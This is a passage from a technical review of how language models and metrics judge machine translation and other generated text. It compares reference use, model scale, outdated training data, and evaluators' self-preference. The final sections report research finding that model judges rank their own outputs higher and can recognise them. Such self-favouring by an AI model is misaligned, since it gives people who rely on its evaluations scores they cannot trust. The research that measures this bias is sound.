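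If Thompson and Post are right, the reference should help more where the model is further behind. Across the 16 language pairs that don't involve Gujarati, the model's BLEU deficit and the gain in tau from using the reference correlate at about 0.58, or 0.49 without German to Czech. This supports the inference only loosely. The model trailed by similar margins on Lithuanian to English and French to German, yet the reference helped four times as much on French to German. BLEU points also aren't quite comparable across languages.

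Gujarati to English is the most extreme case. The model could not translate Gujarati (its BLEU score was 0.4), but it still tied for first place as a metric when given a reference, because comparing two English sentences requires no Gujarati.

### Judging without a reference

Agrawal and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the judge has only the source sentence. They trained models of three sizes on Thompson and Post's data. After removing outlier systems, which can dominate a correlation, they measured how well each model's system-level scores correlated with human ratings.

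| Judge | Parameters | Average correlation with human system scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 473 million | 0.808 |
| Medium model (Thompson and Post's design) | 900 million | 0.858 |
| Large model | 1.8 billion | 0.883 |
| BLEU, with references | none | 0.911 |

The large model did not differ significantly from BLEU, although BLEU used the references. But BLEU is a weak baseline. Another simple metric, chrF, which compares runs of characters with the reference, reached 0.933.

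Agrawal and colleagues had the large model translate the test sets for some of the language pairs, and by BLEU it ranked around the middle of the competition in most of them. So it was scoring, without a reference, many systems that translated better than it did.

For English to German, Agrawal and colleagues also tried a model similar to the winner of the 2019 contest. Its correlation was 0.913, compared with 0.730 for the medium multilingual model and 0.806 for BLEU. An ordinary English-German model reached only 0.726, so specialising in one language pair doesn't explain the improvement. They concluded that the quality of the judging model matters most, although it need not be better than the systems it judges.

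The 0.913 correlation may overstate how good a judge the competition-grade model is. A bias towards systems like itself raises a judge's correlation with human ratings when those systems really are the best. This could have happened here because the model resembles the winning entry, and results from a single language pair are not enough to rule it out.

The averages also hide some failures. On French to German, the large model's correlation was only 0.301, while BLEU's was 0.846. Agrawal and colleagues removed three of the ten systems as outliers, so the figure is noisy, but the smaller models did even worse.

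Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and correlation doesn't measure that directly. The competition included 885 pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly. The next table shows how the large model and BLEU ranked them. Agrawal and colleagues counted a metric as undecided if its scores for the two systems were not significantly different.

| Metric | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
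|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no reference | 778 (88%) | 61 (7%) | 46 (5%) |
| BLEU, with references | 768 (87%) | 37 (4%) | 80 (9%) |

The model got slightly more pairs right than BLEU, mainly because it picked a winner more often. When it picked one, it was wrong 7.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% for BLEU. In another 267 pairs, the human ratings showed no significant difference. The model picked a winner in 229 of these and BLEU in 197.

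A significance test on a judge's scores checks only whether the judge consistently prefers one system. It cannot detect whether that preference is for the quality of the translations or for their style. When the difference is significant, a developer should therefore be less confident than the test suggests that the preferred system is better.

### Does the judge favour systems like itself?

Forced scoring tends to favour the judge's own translations, and it may also favour translations that resemble them. Agrawal and colleagues could not inspect the competing systems to see how closely related they were to the judge, so they measured how similar the outputs were. They had the judge translate the test set and calculated the BLEU score between its translations and each competitor's, treating one set as the reference. They call this score cross-BLEU.

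For each language pair, they took the systems with the highest and lowest cross-BLEU and compared the judge's ranking with the human one. A biased judge should rank the most similar system higher than people do and the least similar system lower. Instead, they found errors in both directions for both kinds of system and concluded there was no evidence of a strong bias.

They suggest that the judge may not have been closely related to any system in the competition. Its average cross-BLEU with the other systems was lower than most of theirs, probably because it was trained on different data. The few systems with even lower averages were mainly commercial online translators and systems built from hand-written rules. The result is therefore some reassurance about judging unrelated systems, but it is little evidence of how a judge would score a closely related one.

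The test could also easily miss a moderate bias, because it used only two systems per language pair and covered only some of the pairs. Cross-BLEU measures shared wording, most of which comes from both systems translating the same sentence correctly. Shared mistakes, such as both systems writing "cat" for "hangover", are more worrying but barely affect BLEU.

Deutsch and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They argue that the high correlation between Prism-src scores and similarity to its pseudo-references shows that the bias exists, and that Agrawal and colleagues found only that it didn't harm the rankings. The correlation doesn't show how large the bias is, but it is useful to distinguish a bias from its effect on rankings.

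Suppose system A is truly better than system B, and the judge's average score for each system is its true quality q plus a judge bias b, which may differ between systems. The judge then ranks them in the wrong order only if

b(B) − b(A) > q(A) − q(B)

If the judge overrates systems A and B by five points each, their ranking does not change. If it overrates B by five points and A by two, it gets the order wrong only when A's true lead is less than three points. The 2019 competition included many systems of very different quality, so a moderate bias could have changed only a few of the rankings.

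Both sides can therefore be right. Someone who only wants to know whether the 2019 rankings were sound can ignore a bias that did not change them. But the same bias could reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems, or of a new pair in which one system is related to the judge. The bias also matters to developers who use the judge's scores to train or select systems.

The hidden-reference argument of Deutsch and colleagues also implies that the judge will penalise changes that make a translation better than the judge's own. If this were the only influence on its scores, a judge whose own translations were of middling quality could not rank the systems that translate better than it does.

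Thompson and Post's results for the four best entries in each language pair are a partial test of this. Without references, Prism's correlation with human ratings was negative in four of the 18 pairs, including -0.41 for English to German. This gives the claim some support, but the correlation was positive in the other 14 pairs, and BLEU did no better even with references. A judge can penalise some good translations unfairly and still rank the systems correctly, as long as the weaker systems lose more points overall.

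### How a weaker writer can still judge

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose every test sentence contains one word with two meanings, like the German "Kater". System A chooses the wrong meaning in 10% of sentences and system B in 20%. The judge would choose the wrong meaning in 30%, so it would be a worse translator than either. It deducts a point whenever a system's choice differs from its own.

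If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the systems, A loses a point in 34% of sentences. In 7% the judge correctly catches a mistake (0.10 × 0.70), and in 27% it wrongly penalises a correct translation (0.90 × 0.30). By the same calculation, B loses a point in 38%. Most of the deductions are unfair, yet the judge still puts A ahead. In general, if a system is wrong at rate e and the judge at rate j, the system loses points at the rate

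j + e(1 − 2j)

This increases with e whenever j is below one half. A judge that is right more often than not will therefore rank the systems correctly, provided there are enough sentences and the mistakes are independent. The judge's errors reduce the measured difference between the systems, here from ten points to four.

A smaller difference takes more sentences to detect. If the two systems' mistakes are also unrelated, the judge would put A ahead in roughly 78% of tests with 100 sentences and more than 99% of tests with 1,600, about the size of a WMT test set. Agrawal and colleagues saw the same general pattern in real data. On a subset of the language pairs, their large model's average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.720 with 100 sentences to 0.807 with 800. BLEU improved by a similar amount, but a reference-free judge can benefit more from larger test sets because adding source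 sentences costs less than adding reference translations.

More sentences don't help if the judge and a system make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge also favours the wrong meaning in every sentence that B gets wrong. The judge then misses all of B's mistakes, and B loses a point only in the 10% of sentences where it is right and the judge is wrong. A still loses a point in 34% of sentences. The judge therefore ranks B far ahead of A, although B makes twice as many mistakes. A longer test would make this incorrect ranking look more certain.

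A judge may also be good at one part of the task and poor at the rest. Thompson and Post scored translations with a language model that cannot translate. They gave it neither the source nor the reference, so its scores could reflect only how natural the translation sounded. Excluding Gujarati, there were ten language pairs with a target other than English, and in seven of them the model still agreed with human raters better than a sentence-level version of BLEU did. However, it would also give a high score to a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

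A human reference can supply knowledge that a judge lacks. If the reference lowered the judge's error rate in the example from 30% to 5%, the measured difference between A and B would rise from four points to nine. Because a person wrote the reference, the judge's mistakes are also less likely to match those of a related system.

### How much a reference is worth

The best measurement of this for Prism comes from *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), which used a much larger collection of human ratings at Microsoft to compare 3,344 pairs of translation systems. Bilingual raters judged the translations against the source text alone, which removes any built-in advantage for metrics that use a reference. Prism picked the better system in 80.6% of pairs with a reference and 73.4% without one, compared with 74.6% for BLEU. In the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings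 differed significantly, Prism was right 94.5% of the time with a reference and 85.3% without.

A judge can also get information from humans through its training. COMET, like COMET-QE, learned from human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues found that it picked the better system in 83.4% of pairs when given a reference, and that its reference-free version did so in 83.2%. Prism depended much more on the reference, perhaps because its training included no human ratings.

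*Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) replaced the human references in WMT data with machine translations and found that metrics then generally agreed less well with human ratings. Prism lost more accuracy than a version of it further trained on human ratings. This fits the idea that such training partly makes up for a poor reference.

Among prompted chatbots, too, weak judges benefit most from references. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose the better of two answers and checked their choices against human ones. When each judge also had a reference answer by GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, and instructions for using it, average accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. The weakest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, rose from 61.2% to 69.6%,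 while the strongest, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

These references came from a stronger model, GPT-4o, so the weak judges relied on its knowledge. That could be a problem if GPT-4o or a related model were among the systems being evaluated, because the judges would then give higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4o's.

Shi and colleagues also found that a strong judge can still benefit from human knowledge. For a set of questions designed to mislead judges, they had people correct some of the references GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% with the corrected set. GPT-4.1 improved by similar amounts.

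A language model's skill at a task does not reliably predict its skill at judging that task. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well models answered questions and how well they judged answers. The correlation was stronger when each model first answered the question and used its own answer as the reference. This method makes it easier to predict which models will judge well, but it ties a judge's verdicts to its own answers, including the wrong ones.

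## Do judges improve as generators improve?

The shared-advances idea predicts that metrics will improve along with the generation models they are built on. There is good evidence that better models are better judges on average. The evidence is mixed for the more demanding claim that judges keep pace with the hardest outputs, so that a new judge is as reliable on a new generator's text as an old judge was on an old generator's. The evidence is mostly against the assumption, common among people choosing a judge, that the best generator is the best judge.

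### Ranking generators and metrics together

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) argued in *Bidimensional Leaderboards* that advances in generators and metrics should benefit each other, but found that they mostly did not. Of the machine translation papers at two major conferences in 2021, 68% used only BLEU for evaluation, and 5% used a newer metric such as COMET.

An ordinary leaderboard ranks generators with a fixed metric. Kasai and colleagues built leaderboards that accept both generators and metrics as entries, covering two translation directions, news summarization and image captioning. Teams submit either a generator's output or a program that computes a metric. The leaderboard runs every metric on every output and correlates the scores for individual outputs with expert ratings. The metric with the highest correlation then ranks the generators. If someone later submits a better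 metric, it re-ranks all the generators, old and new.

The leaderboard also fits a weighted sum of three metrics to the expert ratings. To test it, the researchers fitted the weights on the ratings for all but one generator, then scored the one left out. On some tasks the combination did better than any single metric, which suggests that different metrics detect different faults.

Because some of the texts came from people, Kasai and colleagues could also check whether metrics treat human and machine writing alike. They fitted this model to each metric's scores:

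metric score = β₀ · (1 for machine text, 0 for human text) + β₁ · expert rating + effect of the test example + noise

β₀ is the extra score that a metric gives a machine translation over a human translation of the same sentence when experts rate the two equally. It estimates how much larger the judge bias is for machines than for people. It was significantly above zero for most metrics, especially older ones such as BLEU and ROUGE.

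This bias did little harm while every generator was plainly worse than a human writer. As generators approach human quality, a metric with a positive β₀ will rank them above human writers too early. Circularity can't be the whole cause, since BLEU contains no model. Kasai and colleagues concluded that researchers must keep updating their metrics as generators improve.

Human raters can also fail to keep up as generators improve. Kasai and colleagues used experts because they found that crowdworkers sometimes gave high scores to fluent but inaccurate text and low scores to valid translations worded differently from the reference.

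### Nine GPT models as judges

Agrawal and colleagues had found that larger translation models made better metrics under forced scoring. The improvement was much more abrupt with prompting. Kocmi and Federmann had nine GPT models judge the 2022 WMT entries in three language pairs. The table shows how often each model picked the better of two systems when given the 0-to-100 prompt.

| Model | With reference | Without reference |
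|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Ada | no meaningful answers | no meaningful answers |
| Babbage | 39.1% | 55.8% |
| Curie | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| ChatGPT | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| Davinci-003 | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.8% | 87.6% |

Babbage and Curie returned scores in the right format, but they were close to random. Every model from GPT-3.5 onwards was useful, and GPT-4 beat MetricX XXL, which won the 2022 contest with 85.0%.

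Part of the improvement may have come from following instructions better, not from recognising good translations better. Without a reference, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 86.9% to 62.0% when the prompt asked for one of five verbal labels instead of a number, while GPT-4 reached 91.2% with the same labels. Newer models also weren't always better judges, since ChatGPT did worse than the older Davinci-002.

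GPT-4's lead also held only for ranking whole systems. On single segments, its Kendall's tau when given a reference translation was 0.36 for English to German, 0.36 for English to Russian and 0.38 for Chinese to English. MetricX XXL had 0.36, 0.42 and 0.43.

### Prompted models and trained metrics in 2025 and 2026

The same split appeared on a larger scale in the 2025 WMT evaluation task, where Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic evaluators. Twelve were general-purpose language models, and the organisers gave them one plain prompt with no examples and no reference. The next table shows a selection, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level measure is the version of pairwise accuracy that allows for statistical uncertainty, and the segment-level measure gives credit for correctly predicted ties.

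| Evaluator | Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3) | prompted, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | prompted, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | word vectors compared with reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | characters compared with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | words compared with reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
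| MetricX-25 | trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Mistral 7B | prompted, no reference | 0.527 | 0.274 |

The system-level column supports the claim that better models judge better on average. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 outscored every trained metric, and larger models outscored smaller ones from the same family. Cohere's Command R7B scored 0.568, and its much larger Command A scored 0.812. Aya Expanse scored 0.576 with 8 billion parameters and 0.732 with 32 billion.

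At the segment level the pattern mostly disappears. Claude 4 scored about the same as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 (0.347), and Llama 4 Maverick (0.176) did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (0.269). The organisers also included a control metric that uses only the translation, without the source or a reference. It scored 0.494, higher than all twelve prompted models.

This result does not show that these models cannot assess a single translation. Lavie and colleagues found it surprising and could not fully explain it. They note that the source texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were long and therefore few, and the languages were more varied than in earlier years. Coarse scoring, like GEMBA's frequent 95s, may also have contributed, because a judge gets no credit for giving the same score to two translations that people rated differently. TASER-Ref did well at both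 levels, so a strong model with a reference and a more elaborate procedure can avoid most of the problem.

How developers turn a generator into a judge can matter as much as which generator they start from. Several entries used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues fine-tuned it on human ratings for *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, and the resulting metric outperformed its predecessor. This is the most direct example of the shared-advances idea, although they changed the training procedure and the input format as well as the base model. The metric scored 0.711 at the system level.

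A team from the University of Amsterdam used the same Gemma model for forced scoring, after adjusting it without human ratings so that its probabilities would track quality. This metric scored 0.466, below the 0.509 of a control that is given only the source text and so cannot distinguish between systems. The team also entered the model in the translation contest, so it scored its own translations along with the other entries. Its training differed from that of MetricX-25 in several ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a model built to translate can be a poor judge.

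By 2026, researchers had turned to smaller judges. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists that year's evaluation findings under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score a translation, mark its errors and correct it in one pass. At the system level, these models agreed with people better than traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. If compact models can compete with the largest ones, judging ability must rise more slowly with model size beyond a certain point, and a developer ranking systems may gain little from using the strongest generator.

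### Answering a question and judging an answer

Translation scores don't show whether a judge fails on the same items it would get wrong as a generator. Questions with known answers make this easier to test. *Do Before You Judge* used 21 tasks from seven datasets, including math problems, multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects, and writing tasks. Three relatively weak generators answered 100 questions from each task. Eleven stronger models then answered the same questions and, separately, judged whether each generator's answer was correct.

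Across models, the two abilities went together. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges of the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found strong correlations of this kind, between 0.71 and 0.90, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*

Each judge also seemed to rely on its own knowledge of the question. As a judge, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on the multiple-choice questions it answered correctly itself and 32.7 on those it got wrong. All eleven judges scored higher on the questions they answered correctly, on every dataset shown.

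But much of this gap came from the answers they were judging. Questions that a strong model can answer tend to be easy, so the weaker generators usually got them right too. The judges were also lenient, each overstating the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. When most answers are correct, a lenient judge is usually right, whether or not it could answer the question itself.

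An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a judge ignores the answers it is grading and marks a random 90% of them "correct". The judge can answer all of 100 easy questions and none of 100 hard ones. The generator gets 90 of the easy questions right and 30 of the hard ones. The judge's verdicts will be right on about 82% of the easy questions and 34% of the hard ones, so it will look much more reliable on the questions it can answer.

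Partial correlation removes this effect. The researchers recorded three facts for each question: whether the judge answered it correctly itself (G), whether its verdict on the generator's answer was right (J), and whether the generator's answer was right (A). The ordinary correlation between G and J includes any link that exists only because both depend on A. The partial correlation subtracts that link and rescales what is left:

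r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²) · (1 − r(J, A)²)]

The partial correlation in effect compares correct answers only with correct answers and wrong answers only with wrong ones. For the random judge, r(G, J) is 0.486, which looks like a moderate link. But r(G, A) is 0.612 and r(J, A) is 0.794, and their product is also 0.486, so the partial correlation is zero.

For the real judges it was above zero but small. Across eleven judges and three datasets, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3, and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. The best evidence comes from the multiple-choice questions, which had 4,200 verdicts per judge and gave values from 0.13 to 0.29. The mathematics values are less informative because most of the judges solved nearly all the problems, so there were few failures to compare.

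Across models, skill at answering is strongly linked to skill at judging, and general ability can improve both. Within one model, being able to answer a question is only weakly linked to judging answers to it correctly. These findings are compatible, since a better model can judge better on average and still misjudge answers to questions it can answer itself. When the judges knew the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the generator had given a wrong one, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60%.

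This partly eases the concern about circularity, because the judges' mistakes were not simply copies of their mistakes as generators. But having each judge use its own answer as a reference removes much of that independence. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values passed 0.5. On the multiple-choice questions, the method improved a judge's verdicts only if the model itself answered more than half the questions correctly. Below that level, its wrong answers made the verdicts worse overall.

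### Which models judge best?

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) compared 25 more recent models in *PADMÉ*, this time as judges of agents. The agents handled customer-service tasks for airlines, banks, shops and telephone companies through conversation and software tools. To create pairs of runs in which one was known to be better, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to behave well, acceptably or badly in one respect, such as friendliness, clarity or resolving the customer's problem. They then had two small models check each pair and kept the 1,000 pairs that both models ranked as intended.

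Each judge scored every run separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge got a pair right only if it gave the better run a higher score, so a tie counted as a mistake. Chang and colleagues then correlated accuracy with seven properties of the judges, using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values.

| Property of the judge | Correlation with accuracy | Statistically significant? |
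|---|---|---|
| Share of tied scores | -0.946 | yes |
| Number of different scores used | +0.797 | yes |
| Leniency (average score given) | -0.725 | yes |
| Total parameters (15 models) | +0.725 | yes |
| Active parameters (15 models) | +0.518 | no |
| Reasons before answering by default | +0.404 | no |
| Release date | +0.359 | no |

Larger models were better judges, as the shared-advances idea predicts. Newer models were only slightly better, and with 25 models that trend could be due to chance.

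The strongest predictor was how finely a judge scored. This is partly because the test counts ties as mistakes, and finer scores produce fewer ties. To show how much ties matter, the next table also gives results with half a point for each tie, the average a judge would get by tossing a coin.

| Judge | Accuracy | Ties | Accuracy with half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 87% |
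| Kimi K3 | 83.6% | 6.0% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.5% | 10.1% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 79.4% | 7.8% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 78.7% | 4.9% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5% | 23.4% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 27.4% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.0% | 20.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.8% | 56.9% | 65% |

Giving half credit for ties reduces the range in judges' accuracy from 48 points to 22. Gemma 4 31B trails GPT-5.6-sol by more than ten points in ordinary accuracy but matches it when ties earn half a point. Much of what looks like poor judgment is therefore coarse scoring, which developers might reduce by asking for finer scores or direct comparisons. Chang and colleagues suggest testing different scoring scales.

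These results count against the assumption that the best generator is the best judge. GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in its series, did slightly better than the newer GPT-5.6-sol, and GPT-5.4-mini also beat GPT-5.6-sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, finished behind Llama 3.1 70B, which came out two years earlier. Ranking models by how well they write or answer is a reasonable way to choose candidate judges, but the candidates still need to be tested as judges.

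The ranking of the top judges needs some caution. When people compared a sample of the pairs that passed the check, their majority choice matched the intended order 84.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 matched it 85.1% of the time, so the test probably can't show whether a judge is better than that. The check also removed pairs that the small models ordered differently, including any that only a stronger judge would have got right. Strong judges may therefore have a larger advantage on unfiltered pairs.

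Even after filtering, some pairs were harder than others. The average judge was right on about 73% of pairs in which one run was meant to be bad, and on 63% of pairs that compared an acceptable run with a good one. As generators improve, more comparisons will be between acceptable and good runs.

### Judges and a moving target

A metric's training data can go out of date as generators change. COMET-22, for example, learned from human ratings of translations entered in the 2017 to 2019 WMT competitions, along with one other collection. Kocmi and Federmann report plain pairwise accuracy at the system level, as do Lavie and colleagues, so the 2022 and 2025 competitions can be roughly compared.

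| Metric | 2022 entries | 2025 entries |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| chrF | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| YiSi-1 | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| COMET-22 | 83.9% | 70.1% |
| Prompted GPT model, no reference | 87.6% (GPT-4) | 84.9% (GPT-4.1) |

COMET-22 went from 13 points ahead of BLEU to nearly seven behind. The newer GPT model was no more accurate on the 2025 entries than GPT-4 was on the 2022 entries. The newer model may have been a better judge with a harder task. But the 2025 test also used other languages and longer, more difficult texts, and developers had tuned some of the translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET. The table therefore can't show how much of COMET-22's fall was due to its age.

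In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of outdated training data. They sorted nine open generators from 2024 and early 2025 into two groups by how often they solved olympiad-style mathematics problems in a single attempt. The weak generators, such as Gemma 2 9B, succeeded 17% to 26% of the time, and the strong ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, 42% to 50%. Each test item was a pair of solutions from the same generator, one right and one wrong, and the judge had to pick the right one whichever came first.

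They then trained three models as judges, using either the weak group's solutions or the strong group's. They trained each model in three ways: by imitating a teacher model's correct verdicts, by learning to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones (a method called DPO), or by both. This gave nine combinations of model and method.

All nine judges trained on weak solutions did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining all nine from scratch on strong solutions raised their accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges transferred better to weak solutions, where they scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on weak solutions.

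Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch each time generators improve. For the DPO judges, Singh and colleagues also tried training an old judge further on strong solutions. The last column shows how far this judge still fell short of one trained from scratch on those solutions.

| Judge | Old judge's change from weak to strong solutions | Gain from retraining from scratch | Shortfall after continued training |
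|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | -5.5 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | -1.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 24B | -3.2 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

There is little sign in these numbers that strong generators make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to detect. Adding an old judge's change on strong solutions to the gain from retraining gives the difference between an up-to-date judge on strong solutions and an equally up-to-date judge on weak ones. This difference averages about half a point in favour of the strong solutions over the nine combinations. In this experiment, then, the old judges fell behind because their training data no longer matched the solutions they were judging, and new data largely fixed the problem.

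New questions reduced judges' performance more than new generators did. On average, judges performed almost five points worse on questions they had never seen than on fresh solutions to questions they had trained on. A judge that does well on a familiar test set may therefore be less reliable when developers write a new one to challenge better models.

Singh and colleagues studied small, specially trained judges on problems with a definite answer, and even the strong generators they tested failed at least half the time. Their results don't settle whether a prompted judge can keep pace with a generator as capable as itself on tasks such as translation, where quality is a matter of degree.

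*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Three language models translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language that few people can translate. Metzger then had other models score the translations with a reference-free GEMBA prompt to find the passages that most needed an expert's attention.

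When the judges were models generally regarded as stronger than the translators, the 10% of translations with the worst scores contained 81.6% of the major errors, compared with about 10% for a random sample of the same size. Judges from the same tier as the translators were useful but clearly worse, although none of them scored its own output. Metzger concludes that the method depends on the judge being stronger than the system it checks.

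The labels behind the 81.6% figure came from language models that could consult a human translation, but these models may still make some of the same mistakes as the judges. Metzger therefore also judged 500 items personally, and the stronger judges' scores were still the best reference-free warning signs. If the result holds for other kinds of text, better generators give developers better judges for older systems sooner than for the newest ones, because anyone evaluating the strongest available model has to rely on judges of the same tier or below.

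## Do models favour their own outputs, and why?

The strongest available judge of a new model is often the model itself, and current models favour their own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the average rank the other seven gave them, by a mean of 1.22 positions.

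That figure slightly overstates how far a judge raises its own answer, because the other judges also raise theirs, which pushes this one down. If every judge raised its own answer by k positions, the measure would equal k + k/7, which would make k about 1.07. Since all the judges rank the same answer, writing well does not raise a model's score on this measure. But the measure does not explain why the model that wrote the answer ranks it differently from the other judges. Researchers have proposed that judges recognise their own text, that they favour text that is familiar to them, that they are influenced by labels naming the author, or that they write and judge by the same standards.

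### Probability-based metrics

With forced scoring, the cause is nearly built in, since models write what they find probable. Suppose model p writes texts by sampling from its own probabilities, and q is any other model. Averaged over those texts,

average of log p(y) − average of log q(y) ≥ 0

This difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities. So no other judge gives p's text a higher average score than p does, however good or bad the text is. But the inequality compares judges on the same text, so we need experiments to tell whether a judge also ranks its own text above other models' text.

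He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested this with perplexity, which is the average log-probability H in another form:

perplexity = e^(−H)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on Wikipedia articles and had them continue passages. They scored the continuations with the same three models without fine-tuning, and with a larger model called OPT as an outside check.

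| Judge | Perplexity of small model's text | Medium model's text | Large model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21.08 | 24.35 | 24.36 |
| GPT-2 medium | 23.20 | 17.48 | 19.06 |
| GPT-2 large | 22.87 | 18.56 | 15.04 |
| OPT | 24.24 | 19.08 | 17.20 |

OPT ranked the generators by size, as He and colleagues expected. GPT-2 small ranked the generator based on it first and the large generator last, and GPT-2 medium also ranked the generator based on it above the large one. For each generator's text, the matching judge gave the lowest perplexity, as the inequality predicts, even though the generators had some extra training.

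In a second test, they fine-tuned two sizes each of BART and T5, another general-purpose text model, to summarise news. Each model scored all four sets of summaries by their average log-probability given the article. Every model gave its own summaries the highest score, and the table shows how much lower the others scored.

| Judge | BART-base's summaries | BART-large's | T5-small's | T5-base's |
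|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | own | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| BART-large | 0.079 | own | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| T5-small | 0.132 | 0.170 | own | 0.135 |
| T5-base | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.105 | own |

He et al. had no human ratings of these summaries, but all four judges ranked their own first, and at most one can be right. Each judge scored its own summaries above the next best by more than twice the range of its other three scores. The preference for models of the same family was much weaker. Three judges ranked the other model in their family second, two of them by a very small margin, while T5-small ranked BART-base slightly ahead of T5-base. The bias was also weaker in a version of BARTScore that uses human references.

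Text can be predictable to a language model without being good. When He et al. strung together common four-word phrases at random, the result had a perplexity of 4.5 under the large GPT-2 model, compared with 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs (lower means more predictable).

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, repeated the summary test on a larger scale, with 20 judges built on BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and a model from Cohere. They used 500 articles from each of two news collections. Judges tended to give their highest scores to their own model's summaries, most clearly when the judge and generator matched in both size and fine-tuning. As in the earlier study, the effect was weaker when the judges had reference summaries.

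Fine-tuning data sometimes affected a judge's preferences more than the base model did. T5 judges fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of one-sentence summaries, favoured BART models fine-tuned on XSUM over T5 models that were not. Without references, most BART and GPT judges also gave longer summaries higher scores, and BART's summaries were among the longest. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for a length that the judge and the generator share.

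Liu and colleagues also looked at summaries that experts had already rated. The experts' ratings averaged 4.57 out of 5 for BART, 4.52 for T5 and 3.57 for GPT-2, so BART and T5 were nearly tied. T5 judges still scored T5's summaries higher than other judges did, while BART and GPT judges favoured BART's. None of the 20 judges agreed closely with the experts. Without references, the highest correlation on any aspect of quality was 0.55. This part of the study covered only 100 articles and few of the generators, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement came from self-preference.

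### Do judges recognise their own text?

The cause is less obvious with prompted judges. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that such judges favour their own text because they recognise it. By "recognise" they mean that a model can pick out its own outputs, and they do not claim that it has any notion of itself.

In one study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. In the paired test, each model received one of its own summaries and one from another source. It had to choose the better summary and, in a separate prompt, identify the one it had written. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the two summaries. In the individual test, the model received one summary at a time and had to either rate it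 from one to five or identify whether the summary was its own.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. Recognition was harder when the models were shown only one summary at a time, and GPT-4 then classified almost every summary, including its own, as written by someone else.

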